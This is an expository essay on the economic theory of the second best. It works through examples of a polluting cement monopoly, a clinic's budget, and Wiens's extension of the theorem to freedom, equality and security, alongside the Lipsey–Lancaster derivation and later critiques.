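# The Theory of the Second Best and the Danger of Partially Approximating an Ideal

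## How meeting more of an ideal's conditions can make things worse

The theory of the second best comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks outcomes by how well off they leave people. It concerns what to do when part of the best arrangement is out of reach. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that putting in place every part that is still possible is not, in general, the best policy. Political philosophers later recognised the same problem in their own thinking about just societies.

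The *ideal*, which economists call the first best, is the option with the highest value among those that the accepted limits permit. An option's value is a number assigned by a *value function*, which gives better options higher numbers. Which limits to accept is a choice. An ideal economy still has scarce land and a 24-hour day, but it has no monopolies. Some obstacles are harder to classify. The cost of gathering information looks like a fact of nature, but Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, treats it as a departure from the ideal, because a government can sometimes gather the information once and pass it on for less than each person would have spent.

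A *condition* is a requirement that the ideal satisfies. Suranovic's *The Theory of the Second-Best* lists four for a perfectly competitive economy: each firm's price equals its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), the ratio of any two prices matches the rate at which each consumer would swap one good for the other, long-run profits are zero, and supply equals demand for every good. One could recognise the ideal by these conditions, but people don't want a price to equal marginal cost for its own sake. They want the results such prices bring when the other conditions are also met. When some of those conditions are not met, setting a price equal to marginal cost can make things worse.

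The *second best* is the most valuable option available when at least one of the ideal's conditions cannot be met. Usage varies. Suranovic calls any economy with a monopoly or similar flaw a second-best equilibrium, and Lipsey and Lancaster themselves spoke of a "second best situation" wherever the first best was unachievable. The term is more useful if it refers only to the best remaining option. *Approximation* is the method of choosing the available option whose features most resemble the ideal's. Even when only one feature matters, the option closest to the ideal may not be the most valuable. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz imagines a feature whose ideal amount is 7 when only amounts below 6 are available. The best available amount may well be 2, in which case someone who picks 5.9 because it is near 7 has chosen badly.

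### A polluting monopolist

Suppose one firm makes all the cement in a region. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, so each cut of 1 in the price sells one more unit. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 30 of damage to the neighbours through dust and smoke. The firm does not pay for that damage, so the full cost of a unit is 50.

Welfare is what the cement is worth to its buyers minus its full cost. The worth of Q units to buyers is the area under the demand line, 100Q − Q²/2. Subtracting 50Q leaves

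W = 50Q − Q²/2.

The price and any tax drop out of this formula because they only move money from one party to another. (This is also a value judgment, since it counts a pound of profit as equal to a pound in a buyer's pocket.) Welfare peaks at 1,250 when Q = 50, where the buyer values the last unit at exactly its full cost. The formula can also be written as W = 1,250 − (Q − 50)²/2, so the loss depends only on how far output is from 50, whether above or below.

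The ideal has two conditions. One is competitive pricing, meaning that rivalry pushes the price down to what a unit costs the seller, including any tax. The other is a tax of 30 a unit, equal to the damage each unit does. With both in place, the price is 50 and people buy 50 units.

Unlike a competitive seller, a monopolist must lower its price on every unit to sell one more, so an extra unit brings in 100 − 2Q, which is less than the price. The firm expands only until this extra revenue falls to its cost per unit. Without the tax, that cost is 20, so the firm sells 40 units at 60 each. The tax raises the cost to 50, so the firm sells 25 units at 75 each. Competitive firms that pay no tax would sell 80 units at 20 each.

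| Competitive pricing | Tax equal to damage | Price | Output | Welfare | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 96% |
| Yes | No | 20 | 80 | 800 | 64% |
| No | Yes | 75 | 25 | 937.5 | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 100% |

The shares take a region with no cement at all, where welfare is 0, as their zero.

The untaxed monopoly meets the fewest conditions of the four cases, yet it comes a close second because its two flaws push output in opposite directions. Unpriced pollution makes cement too cheap, so a competitive industry sells 80 units when 50 would be right. A monopolist cuts output by 40 units to increase its profit. The right cut is 30, so the monopolist produces only 10 units too few.

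Removing the monopoly without imposing the tax also removes the monopoly's restraint on output, which doubles to 80. Every unit beyond the fiftieth is worth less to its buyer than the 50 it costs the firm and the neighbours together. If the tax is imposed but the monopoly remains, the firm, which was already making slightly too little, cuts output by another 15 units. Buyers valued those units at between 60 and 75 each, against a full cost of 50, so the region loses an average of 17.5 on each, or 262.5 in all.

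A *reversal* is a case in which meeting one more of the ideal's conditions lowers value. The table has two, both starting from the untaxed monopoly: competition lowers welfare by 400, and the tax lowers it by 262.5. A *shortfall* is the value lost by leaving a condition unmet when meeting it would help. In the taxed monopoly, the lack of competition is a shortfall of 312.5, and in the untaxed competitive industry, the lack of the tax is a shortfall of 450. The same tax therefore raises welfare by 450 if the industry is competitive and lowers it by 262.5 if the industry is a monopoly, so its value depends on the market structure.

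Now suppose competition is impossible, perhaps because the region can support only one plant, and the regulator controls only the tax. With a tax of t, the firm makes 40 − t/2 units. To get 50 units, the regulator must set t at −20, paying the polluter 20 for every unit it makes. The ideal policy is a tax of 30, but the second-best policy is a subsidy of 20. The subsidised monopoly reaches the full 1,250 only because output is the only thing to get right in this example. If the plant could also fit filters, a payment per unit would give it no reason to do so, and the regulator would want two tools, a charge on the smoke and a subsidy on the cement. If voters will not accept subsidising a polluter, the best remaining tax is zero.

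Whether each step helps depends on the damage per unit, with everything else held the same. When the damage is below 20, competition without the tax improves on the untaxed monopoly, because the monopoly's output was much too low, while the tax without competition does harm. When the damage is above about 53, the tax alone helps and competition alone does harm. At a damage of 60, for example, the untaxed monopoly is worth 0, the taxed one 150, and the ideal 200. Between 20 and 53, which includes the 30 used in the example, either step does harm by itself. The textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* makes the general point that a competitive market always produces too much of a polluting good, while an uncompetitive one may produce too much or too little. The example proves that reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

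### The same problem in a real industry

Economists have argued about that frequency since 1969, when James Buchanan, writing about this kind of tax, argued that a tax equal to the full damage is appropriate only in competitive industries. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from charging polluters would probably far exceed any loss from monopoly pricing. Which of them is right about a given industry has to be measured, and Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) did this for US cement in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*. Cement suits the question well because it emits a great deal of carbon, a few firms dominate the industry, and imports have supplied more than a fifth of the market.

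They modeled cement firms that enter and leave regional markets, invest in capacity and choose output taking their rivals into account, then added a carbon price. According to the summary in Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, charging firms the full damage from their carbon lowered welfare whenever that damage was less than $40 a ton. At $30 a ton, with firms buying every permit at auction, the loss was $18 billion. Part of the loss arose as in the monopolist example above, since firms that already held back output held back more, and some closed. The rest came from a flaw absent from that example. Foreign plants, which paid nothing for their carbon, took over some of the sales and polluted just as much.

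With carbon damage at $45 a ton, the best available tax was $5 in coastal markets, which are open to imports, and $15 inland. Adding a matching charge on the carbon in imported cement, which covers the foreign plants, raised the best coastal tax to $25. This was closer to the ideal of $45 but still well short of it, because the firms' market power remained.

These results come from a simulation, so they depend on its assumptions about how cement firms compete. They also depend on the estimated damage from each ton of carbon. When that estimate was above $40, two of the policies raised welfare even at the full charge. One added the border charge, and the other gave firms free permits in proportion to their output. Buchanan's worry was sound for this industry at low estimates of the damage, but it weakens as the estimate rises, much as it does in the example when the damage passes 53.

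### Why the problem matters outside one market

In economics, the ideal's conditions fail nearly everywhere at once. Lipsey's list of departures includes firms that set their own prices, taxes and tariffs, incomplete information, missing markets, and people whose satisfaction depends on what their neighbours have. Reforms, however, come one at a time, with a merger ruling one year and a tariff cut the next. Lipsey finds that graduate students trained in general theory, when asked about a taxed market, typically propose removing the tax without asking what else is wrong. The same reasoning can also be used to justify government intervention. Suranovic points out that where a market has some flaw, it is always possible in principle to design a tariff or other trade policy that raises national welfare, though a domestic policy aimed at the flaw itself would generally do better.

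Political philosophers come to the problem through John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that theorists should first describe a perfectly just society and then use that description to judge existing institutions. Copying individual features of the ideal society, however, can do harm. If everyone followed just rules, nobody would need an office that compensates victims of injustice. A real country that closed such an office would resemble the ideal in one more respect, but its victims would be worse off. Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends the theorem from prices and taxes to the principles a society should aim at, arguing that the danger affects these principles as well as institutions.

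Writers on the long-term future have recently begun to describe what may follow advanced AI as the last column of the table describes cement. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) scores a future as a fraction of the best achievable one, with near-term extinction at zero. A future that scores at least 90% counts as "near-best". MacAskill suspects that humanity will probably survive the century and then get less than a tenth of what it could have had. If so, improving the futures in which people survive would be a very large task. On the same scale, the untaxed cement monopoly would count as near-best while meeting none of the ideal's conditions.

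Whether a step towards the ideal improves welfare is therefore a separate question from how close welfare already is to its maximum. In the example, neither step is an improvement alone, but the two together are, so a regulator who can take only one needs a better test than whether it brings the region closer to the ideal. Because welfare is already at 96% of its maximum, it can rise by at most 50. That percentage doesn't show how to achieve the gain, and the two most obvious reforms would lower it to 64% or 75%.

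## Writing the ideal as a maximisation problem and deriving the theorem

The cement example has one market, one formula for welfare and a known figure for the damage. Lipsey and Lancaster wanted a result for a whole economy, in which thousands of quantities depend on one another. Their proof also applies outside economics, because it does not depend on what the quantities are.

Lipsey and Lancaster were arguing against the idea that every step towards competition is a step towards efficiency. Economists had shown that perfectly competitive markets produce an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could be better off unless somebody else were worse off. No real economy is perfectly competitive, but the result seemed to imply that getting closer would always help. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the conventional wisdom before 1956 was "piecemeal policy",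 which meant getting price equal to marginal cost wherever a government could, whatever was happening in other markets. Lipsey and Lancaster's article seems to have come as a shock.

### From customs unions to a general result

Trade theory had already given reasons to doubt the advice. Members of a customs union drop the tariffs on one another's goods and keep a common tariff on everyone else's. Since free trade everywhere was the ideal, a union looked like a step toward it. In 1950 Jacob Viner showed that a union could do harm. Suppose France taxes all imported steel and buys from America, the cheapest producer, then forms a union with Germany. French buyers may switch to German steel because it no longer carries the tariff. France as a whole now pays a foreign supplier more for each ton, and its treasury loses the revenue it collected on American steel. Lipsey, then a doctoral student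 at the London School of Economics, found that the buyers' gain from a lower price could outweigh this loss, so a union might help or harm.

Lipsey summarises the tariff example that went into the 1956 article. A small country makes one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z, at fixed world prices. The government cannot change its tariff on Z and must choose one for Y. The ideal has no tariffs at all, so piecemeal policy recommends zero. The best tariff on Y actually depends on how people use the goods:

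- If people use Y together with Z, like sugar with tea, the best policy is a subsidy on Y. Cheap sugar sells more of the tea that the tariff is holding back.
- If people use Y together with the home-made X, the tariff on Y should be higher than the one on Z. People already buy too much X because it is the only untaxed good, and a dearer Y reduces its sales.
- If Y can replace either of the others, the best tariff lies between zero and the tariff on Z.

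Free trade in Y is not the best policy in any of these cases.

Accounts differ on who first saw the general principle behind such examples. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares three of them. Lancaster remembered that he and Lipsey saw it simultaneously in conversation and then began writing separately, each unaware of what the other was doing. Lipsey remembered having the idea while reading an article on customs unions and telling Lancaster, who had formed similar doubts from Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis*. In Lipsey's version, Lancaster found a proof that same afternoon and sent it to the *Review of Economic Studies*. Lipsey dated the discovery to 1954 in one place and to the academic year 1955–56 in another. Harry Johnson, one of the journal's editors, had the two combine their drafts. In a 1972 letter, Johnson accused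 Lancaster of trying to secure priority with a hasty draft, credited the idea to Lipsey, and then added in brackets that it was really Johnson's own.

Gradoz does not try to settle the matter. Pareto and Samuelson had both made the basic observation earlier, and James Meade had used the phrase "second best" in a 1955 book. Because of the haste, the article was printed with errors in its demonstrations, and both authors later reprinted a corrected version. Its informal statements of the main result are also looser than the proof, so the proof is worth following.

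### The ideal as a set of exchange rates

Suppose a clinic divides a fixed budget among nurses, medicines and rooms in shares x, y and z, so that x + y + z = 1, and that its value is the product xyz. The clinic is then worth nothing if any share is zero, and each kind of spending is more useful when there is more of the other two.

Lipsey and Lancaster's general problem has the same two parts: a value function F(x₁, …, xₙ) of n amounts, and a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 that limits which combinations are possible. For the clinic, F is xyz and G is x + y + z − 1. Both functions must be smooth, so that a small change in the amounts makes only a small change in value. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* points out that this smoothness makes the result surprising. When value changes gradually, settling for something close to the ideal looks sensible.

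F₁ is the extra value per unit from a small addition to x₁, with the other amounts held fixed, and Fₙ is the same for xₙ. Dividing F₁ by Fₙ gives the *marginal rate of substitution*, the amount of xₙ that would just make up for losing one unit of x₁. In the clinic, an extra pound on nurses adds value in proportion to yz and an extra pound on rooms adds value in proportion to xy, so the rate is yz/xy, or z/x. If the clinic spends 20% on nurses and 40% on rooms, the rate is 2, which means it would take two more pounds on rooms to make up for one pound less on nurses.

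Similarly, G₁ measures how much of the constraint's limit a little more x₁ uses up. The ratio G₁/Gₙ is the *marginal rate of transformation*, the extra xₙ made possible by giving up one unit of x₁. For the clinic it is 1, because a pound not spent on nurses buys a pound's worth of rooms.

At the ideal, the two rates must be equal, because if they differ, some small exchange improves matters. The clinic spending 20% on nurses and 40% on rooms can move a pound from rooms to nurses, where it is worth twice as much, and should keep doing so until the advantage disappears.

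The general derivation uses a technique named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, which puts a price on the constraint. Define

L = F − λG,

where λ (lambda) is the value to be gained by loosening the constraint slightly. At the best option no small change in any amount can raise L, so for every i from 1 to n

Fᵢ − λGᵢ = 0.

Moving λGᵢ to the other side and dividing the equation for xᵢ by the one for xₙ removes λ:

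Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

There are n − 1 of these equations, one for each amount other than the reference, xₙ. They are *ratio conditions* because each concerns the balance between two amounts, whereas a *level condition* fixes a single amount.

In an economy, the amounts are quantities of goods and F is social welfare. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, uses fruit as an example. Apples cost $3 a pound and bananas $1, so shoppers buy until they value another pound of apples as much as three more pounds of bananas. If growing another pound also costs $3 for apples and $1 for bananas, the economy can grow three more pounds of bananas in place of one pound of apples, so the ratio condition holds. Now suppose a monopolist charges $3 for coconuts that cost $1.50 to produce. Shoppers value another coconut as much as another pound of apples, although the resources that grow a pound of apples could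 produce two coconuts. The economy therefore produces too few coconuts, and the ratio condition fails for apples and coconuts.

For the clinic, the conditions are z/x = 1 and z/y = 1. The ideal is therefore to spend a third of the budget on each item, which gives a value of 1/27.

### Blocking one condition

Lipsey and Lancaster then supposed that something prevents one of the conditions from holding:

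F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1.

The number k measures the size of the distortion. If k were 1, the equation would be the ideal's own condition. A monopolist who always charges k times marginal cost would satisfy the equation. A critic objected that real monopolists vary their mark-ups as demand changes, and Lipsey agreed but replied that the fixed k was only an illustration. Lipsey and Lancaster also meant their single constraint to stand for the many in a real economy.

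Finding the second best is a matter of repeating the same procedure with the block as an additional constraint:

L′ = F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k·G₁/Gₙ).

Here β (beta) does the job that λ did before, and μ (mu) is the corresponding price on the block. If μ were zero, the block would cost nothing, because the best option would satisfy it anyway. Setting the effect of each small change to zero now gives

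Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0.

The new term, Hᵢ, measures how much a little more of xᵢ shifts the blocked balance. Written out, it is

Hᵢ = (Fₙ·F₁ᵢ − F₁·Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k·(Gₙ·G₁ᵢ − G₁·Gₙᵢ)/Gₙ²,

where F₁ᵢ is the change in F₁ when xᵢ rises slightly, and the other double subscripts work the same way. Most of this detail matters little for what follows. The important fact is that a term of this kind appears in the equation for every amount, including amounts that have no part in the block.

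Dividing by the equation for xₙ, as before, gives

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ/Gₙ) × [1 + (μ/β)(Hᵢ/Gᵢ)] / [1 + (μ/β)(Hₙ/Gₙ)].

The left side and the first factor on the right make up the old condition, which still holds only if the two bracketed expressions are equal. Since μ is not zero, that requires Hᵢ/Gᵢ to equal Hₙ/Gₙ, which means that using a little more of the limit on xᵢ shifts the blocked balance exactly as much as using the same amount on xₙ. Nothing guarantees this. Because xₙ is one of the two amounts in the blocked pair, increasing it will usually shift the balance a good deal, while increasing xᵢ may not shift it at all.

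In the ideal, each amount matters only for its direct contribution to value and for what it uses up. Once a balance is blocked, each amount also matters for its effect on that balance, and the old conditions leave that effect out.

### The clinic with one fixed rule

Suppose the clinic's landlord insists on a contract under which rooms always cost twice as much as nurses, so that z = 2x. This blocks the condition z = x, with k = 2. The clinic still controls its spending on medicines, which in the ideal equals its spending on rooms and its spending on nurses. Medicines can now equal one or the other, but not both, so a manager who wants to keep the rest of the ideal must first choose which part to keep.

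Neither is the best choice. For the clinic, the three equations of the previous step are

yz − β + μz/x² = 0,

xz − β = 0,

xy − β − μ/x = 0.

The middle equation, for medicines, has no μ because medicines do not affect the balance between nurses and rooms. Eliminating β and μ leaves 2y = x + z, so medicines should get the average of what nurses and rooms get. This agrees with the ideal's rule only when all three amounts are equal. Combining it with the budget and the contract gives x = 2/9, y = 1/3 and z = 4/9.

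The table compares the options, and repeats the exercise for a contract that makes rooms cost ten times as much as nurses.

| Contract | Medicines set equal to | Nurses | Medicines | Rooms | Share of the ideal's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ideal) | Both | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Rooms twice nurses | Rooms | 20% | 40% | 40% | 86.4% |
| Rooms twice nurses | Nurses | 25% | 25% | 50% | 84.4% |
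| Rooms twice nurses | Neither (second best) | 22.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Rooms ten times nurses | Rooms | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 29.2% |
| Rooms ten times nurses | Nurses | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 15.6% |
| Rooms ten times nurses | Neither (second best) | 6.1% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 33.1% |

When the clinic spends 40% on medicines, 40% on rooms and 20% on nurses, an extra pound on medicines is worth exactly as much as an extra pound on rooms, so the ideal's condition gives no reason to change anything. But under the contract, every £3 taken from medicines puts £2 into rooms and £1 into nurses. The £2 is worth as much as before, while the £1 is worth twice as much because nurses are scarce. Moving 3% of the budget in this way raises the clinic from 86.4% to 88.1% of the ideal's value.

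In the milder case, keeping medicines equal to rooms loses only 2.5 percentage points, compared with the 11.1 points lost to the contract even with the best possible response. With the harsher contract, the same policy loses 3.9 points out of a possible 33.1, or about 12% of the value the clinic could still have achieved. That proportion never exceeds 16%, however lopsided the contract becomes. Keeping medicines equal to nurses is much more dangerous, losing more than half of the remaining value in the ten-to-one case and nearly all of it in extreme ones. The theorem establishes that following an ideal's remaining conditions can be a mistake, but the size of the error depends on the functions, on k, and on which condition the clinic tries to save.

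Meeting another condition may still improve on the present state. The theorem compares an option that meets the remaining conditions with the best option available, whereas a manager usually starts from neither. Under the milder contract, a clinic that spends only 10% of its budget on medicines has 48.6% of the ideal's value, and it would gain a great deal by making medicines equal to rooms. The same move would hurt a clinic that already spends between about 27% and 40% on medicines, and help one outside that range. Wiens concludes more generally that, while one condition remains unmet, nobody can tell without knowing the details whether meeting more of the others will improve on the present state.

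In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, the amounts are freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s), each running from 0 to 1. A society's value is their product, and the constraint f + e²s² = 1 keeps it from having all three in full. The ideal society has freedom at about 0.67 and the other two at about 0.76. The article then doubles the ideal ratio of freedom to security to test whether the society should still keep the ideal ratio of freedom to equality. The second-best societies all have freedom at 0.8, and equality and security at any levels whose product is about 0.45, which gives them 93% of the ideal's value.

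This example does not show a condition that is still attainable but no longer worth meeting. Both of the ideal's ratio conditions reduce to f = 2e²s², and the block requires f = 4e²s², so no society with any value could meet the second condition once the first is blocked. Every society that satisfies both the constraint and the block also has the same value, so there is nothing to choose between them. The clinic example does show such a condition, because the clinic could still make medicines equal to rooms but would be wrong to do so. The extension from goods to social principles still holds because it rests on the general derivation, which applies to any smooth F and G.

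### What the proof does and does not establish

Suppose an ideal maximises a smooth value function under a smooth constraint, and one of its ratio conditions is not met. According to the theorem, the most valuable remaining option need not satisfy the other ratio conditions, even if they can still be satisfied.

The 1956 article contains two informal versions of the theorem. In one, the remaining conditions are "in general, no longer desirable". In the other, the second best is attainable "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". The second version is too strong, as Wiens notes, because the other conditions remain optimal for some functions. Wiens adds that the result also holds when the unmet condition could be met, for example when a government could remove a tariff but chooses not to.

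A small change to the clinic example shows that a single block need not overturn all the remaining conditions. If the clinic also buys transport, and its value is the product of all four shares of the budget, the ideal is to spend a quarter on each item. Under the contract that makes the clinic spend twice as much on rooms as on nurses, the second best is to spend a sixth on nurses, a third on rooms, and a quarter each on medicines and transport. Spending on medicines and transport should still be equal, as in the ideal, because moving a pound between them does not affect nurses or rooms and so cannot breach the contract. This relies on *separability*, meaning that the trade-off between two features does not depend on the amount of a third. The ideal's other conditions on medicines fail, since spending on medicines should no longer equal spending on rooms or nurses.

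Much larger sets of conditions can survive in the same way. Hammond (2000), in *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*, observes that Lipsey and Lancaster's sweeping claim is valid under particular assumptions about the distortion. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under different assumptions, production should remain efficient even though the economy as a whole cannot reach its ideal. In their model, the government can tax or subsidise each good separately but cannot make lump-sum transfers, which are payments that do not depend on what people do.

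Philosophers have often mistaken the stronger wording for the theorem. Hammerton and Patra correct two examples in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*. In one of them, Robert Goodin wrote in 2012 that Lipsey and Lancaster's version would make the second best "necessarily not" identical to the ideal in any respect, and he proposed the weaker claim that it is "not necessarily" identical. Hammerton and Patra reply that the proof only supported the weaker claim. It shows that one cannot validly argue from "this is part of the ideal" to "this is part of the second best", but it does not show that the two have nothing in common. Goodin had some excuse, since the 1956 article refers to departing from *all* the other conditions.

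In 2007, Geoffrey Brennan described an ideal with three interrelated conditions and wrote that if one is blocked, the best feasible option will in general violate all three. Hammerton and Patra object that the other two merely need not hold. The difference is smaller here, because "in general" allows exceptions. In the derivation, a condition survives only when Hᵢ/Gᵢ equals Hₙ/Gₙ. Where every quantity affects every other, as Lipsey thinks they do in real economies, that equality would usually be a coincidence. Brennan's sentence is a reasonable prediction about such a case, but the proof contains no estimate of how often the conditions fail.

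Goodin's phrase "in any respect" is also wrong because the theorem is about ratios, and an ideal has other features. As Schwarz points out, Lipsey and Lancaster did not show that the best remaining option must change the ideal amount of everything. In the clinic, medicines get exactly a third of the budget in the ideal, and they still do when rooms cost twice or ten times as much as nurses, even though every ratio between two items has changed.

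The word "conditions" is also commonly misread. An economist's model of the ideal has inputs, such as the assumptions that there are no monopolies and that everyone is fully informed, and outputs derived from them, such as the equality between the rates of substitution and transformation. Both can be called "conditions", but the condition that fails in the proof is always one of the outputs, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, whatever causes the failure. Wiens argues that philosophers have mostly taken it to be an input, and so have concluded that if any background assumption of an ideal theory is false, the theory's principles may be the wrong ones to aim at.

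Lipsey and Lancaster did not prove that conclusion, though it may be true. A model's outputs can still hold when one of its assumptions is false. For instance, perfect competition is sufficient for an efficient outcome but not necessary, so an economy without it could in principle still be efficient.

Wiens applies the distinction to Rawls, who derived principles of justice for a society he assumed had no dealings across its borders. One principle requires equal basic liberties for everyone. Another, the difference principle, allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst off. Real societies trade with each other, and people move between them, but on Wiens's reading this alone does not make the theorem apply. It does apply when a society fails to secure equal basic liberties, because one of Rawls's principles is then unmet. The difference principle is then not necessarily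 the right one for that society to pursue next, even if the society could satisfy it completely.

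## Checking whether the theorem's warning applies

Knowing that a clinic or a society falls short of its ideal is not enough to determine whether it should keep following the rest of that ideal. The answer depends first on what prevents it from meeting the ideal, and also on whether the parts of the ideal affect one another's value and whether value rises gradually or in jumps. People can often settle these questions without calculating the second-best option.

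### What stands in the way

An obstacle can change what something costs, cap the amount of it, or fix the balance between two things. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that only a fixed balance gives reason to doubt the ideal's remaining conditions. The table shows the best response to each obstacle for the clinic, whose value is the product of its spending on nurses, medicines and rooms.

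| Obstacle | Nurses | Medicines | Rooms | Share of the ideal's value | Items that should still get equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ideal) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% | All |
| Medicines cost twice as much | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% | All |
| Medicines limited to 20% of the budget | 40% | 20% | 40% | 86.4% | Nurses and rooms |
| Rooms must cost twice as much as nurses | 22.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 88.9% | None |

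When the price of medicines doubles, the clinic gets half as many for its money and so half the value, but it should divide its budget as before. A manager who had written the ideal down as equal quantities, instead of equal spending, would go wrong here. Buying medicines in the old proportion to nurses and rooms would take half the budget and leave the clinic with 42.2% of the ideal's value instead of 50%. Both versions come from a more basic rule, which still holds: the last pound spent on each item should be worth the same. Wiens states the equivalent for moral principles, that the right balance between two goods depends on what each costs in terms of the other. (Spending stays at exactly a third because value is a product. With another value function, the same rule might move money towards medicines or away from them.)

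The cap on medicines frees some money, which the clinic should split evenly between nurses and rooms. Both amounts rise above their ideal levels, but the balance between them stays the same. This is because the cap adds a term only to the equation for medicines and does not change the equations for nurses and rooms, whatever the smooth value function. A manager who kept nurses at their ideal level of a third and gave the rest to rooms would get 84% of the ideal's value instead of 86.4%.

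Even under a cap, someone can go wrong by following the wrong condition. The ideal also requires equal spending on nurses and medicines, and the clinic could still meet that condition by cutting nurses to 20% as well. It would then have 64.8% of the ideal's value, a quarter less than it could have had. Wiens argues that nobody should find this surprising, since people expect to rebalance around something in short supply. This fairly describes how a cap differs from the landlord's contract, but it does not mean that every attainable condition is still worth meeting.

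The contract invalidates more of the ideal's rules because it adds a term to the equations for both nurses and rooms. In a clinic with three items, every balance involves at least one of those two, so none of the balances still holds.

To tell a cap from a fixed balance, one can check whether the limit moves when something else changes. A national shortage that limits the clinic to a certain quantity of a drug is a cap, because hiring a nurse does not change that quantity. The contract sets a fixed balance, because every pound spent on nurses requires two on rooms. The cement monopolist is easy to misclassify. It holds its price above its cost by an amount that depends on both, which is much closer to a fixed balance than to a cap. It responds to a pollution tax by cutting output further, and welfare falls. A regulator who saw the firm sell 40 units and treated 40 as a cap would expect the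 tax to do no harm, since a tax on a fixed output only moves money around.

Economists have become more careful about where the obstacle comes from. Early studies took distortions in some industries as given and asked whether the government should follow the ideal's rules in the industries it controlled. Hammond calls the constraints in Lipsey and Lancaster's theory "ad hoc". According to Boadway's *Second-Best Theory* (2017), economists now often trace the distortions to limits on a government's policy instruments. They then derive the form of the obstacle instead of choosing it, which matters because the form determines which of the ideal's conditions still apply.

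### Freedom, equality and security

Political philosophers mostly assumed that the theory of second best applied only to means. Goodin, for example, held in 1995 that circumstances change which institutions are best but don't change the fundamental values. Wiens replies that the theorem's derivation includes nothing about institutions, so its quantities can just as well be amounts of freedom, equality and security.

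The level and ratio conditions from the last section then become moral principles. A level principle might require that every citizen have enough to meet basic needs. A ratio principle might require that a society meet basic material needs before equalising political rights. The theorem's warning carries over to the ratio principles.

The extension covers only principles that follow from comparing whole societies on more basic criteria and choosing the best. Someone who holds that torture is wrong whatever else a society achieves did not derive that principle by maximising anything, so the theorem does not apply to it. The model also does not cover the value function, which the philosopher must settle beforehand. Wiens leaves open whether another model could cover those deeper judgments.

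The article then applies the three obstacles to its example, in which value is f·e·s and the constraint is f + e²s² = 1. If equality and security come to require giving up twice as much freedom, the society should keep freedom at 0.67 and lower the other two from 0.76 to 0.64. If something limits equality to 0.6, the society should keep freedom at 0.67 and raise security to 0.96. Wiens concludes that the limit on equality upsets the ideal balance between freedom and equality but not the balance between freedom and security. Fixing the ratio of freedom to security is supposed to upset both.

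The example cannot support these last two contrasts. Equality and security appear in the value function only as the product e·s, and in the constraint only as the square of that product. So the society is choosing between two things, freedom and e·s, and has only one balance to get right. This is why both ratio principles reduce to f = 2e²s², as shown in the last section, and why blocking one blocks the other.

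It also means that any society with freedom at 0.67 and an e·s of about 0.577 is ideal, whether it has equality and security at 0.76 each or equality at 0.6 and security at 0.96. Capping equality at 0.6 therefore doesn't lower the best achievable value. The society moves from one ideal to another, and both ratio principles still hold. A cap lowers that value only when it is below about 0.577, because security is then at its maximum of 1 and cannot rise to compensate. With equality capped at 0.5, the best society has freedom at 0.75 and 97.4% of the ideal's value, and it violates both principles.

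These figures come from the May 2019 preprint. The abstract of the published version of *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* makes the same general argument. Wiens's list of publications links to corrections for two other works but not for this one. The general theorem is unaffected because its derivation does not depend on the example, and the article notes that other functions would have worked.

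A small change to the constraint gives the example the two different ratio principles it lacks. Under e²s², a society with full security and no equality gives up no freedom, which is odd. If equality and security each use up some freedom separately, the constraint becomes f + e² + s² = 1. The ideal then has all three at 0.5, and its ratio principles are f = 2e² and f = 2s².

| Situation | Freedom | Equality | Security | Share of the ideal's value |
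|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Equality limited to 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 80.2% |
| Freedom must be 4s² (second best) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 93.0% |
| Freedom must be 4s², and the society keeps f = 2e² | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 92.4% |

Now the cap and the fixed ratio both have the effects Wiens described. Under the cap, the best society still satisfies f = 2s², though its levels of freedom and security have both risen. Under the fixed ratio, the society could keep the ideal balance between freedom and equality, but it would be slightly better off if it did not. Keeping the balance loses only 0.6 of a percentage point, so in this case the principle is wrong but not dangerous.

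### Whether the trade-offs depend on one another

A fixed balance between nurses and rooms upsets every condition that involves either of them. Whether it also upsets other conditions depends on separability, which the last section illustrated with a clinic that also buys transport. Economists have studied which conditions separability protects since at least *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best* (Davis and Whinston, 1962). *The validity of piecemeal second-best policy* (Blackorby, Davidson and Schworm, 1991) also examines the question.

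That clinic should still spend equally on medicines and transport, because neither alters how much more it would have to spend on rooms to make up for spending a pound less on nurses. More transport could alter that rate, for instance by letting patients come to the clinic instead of waiting for a nurse to visit. If it did, and if the obstacle were a fixed rate rather than a fixed split of the money, the condition linking transport to medicines would usually fail too.

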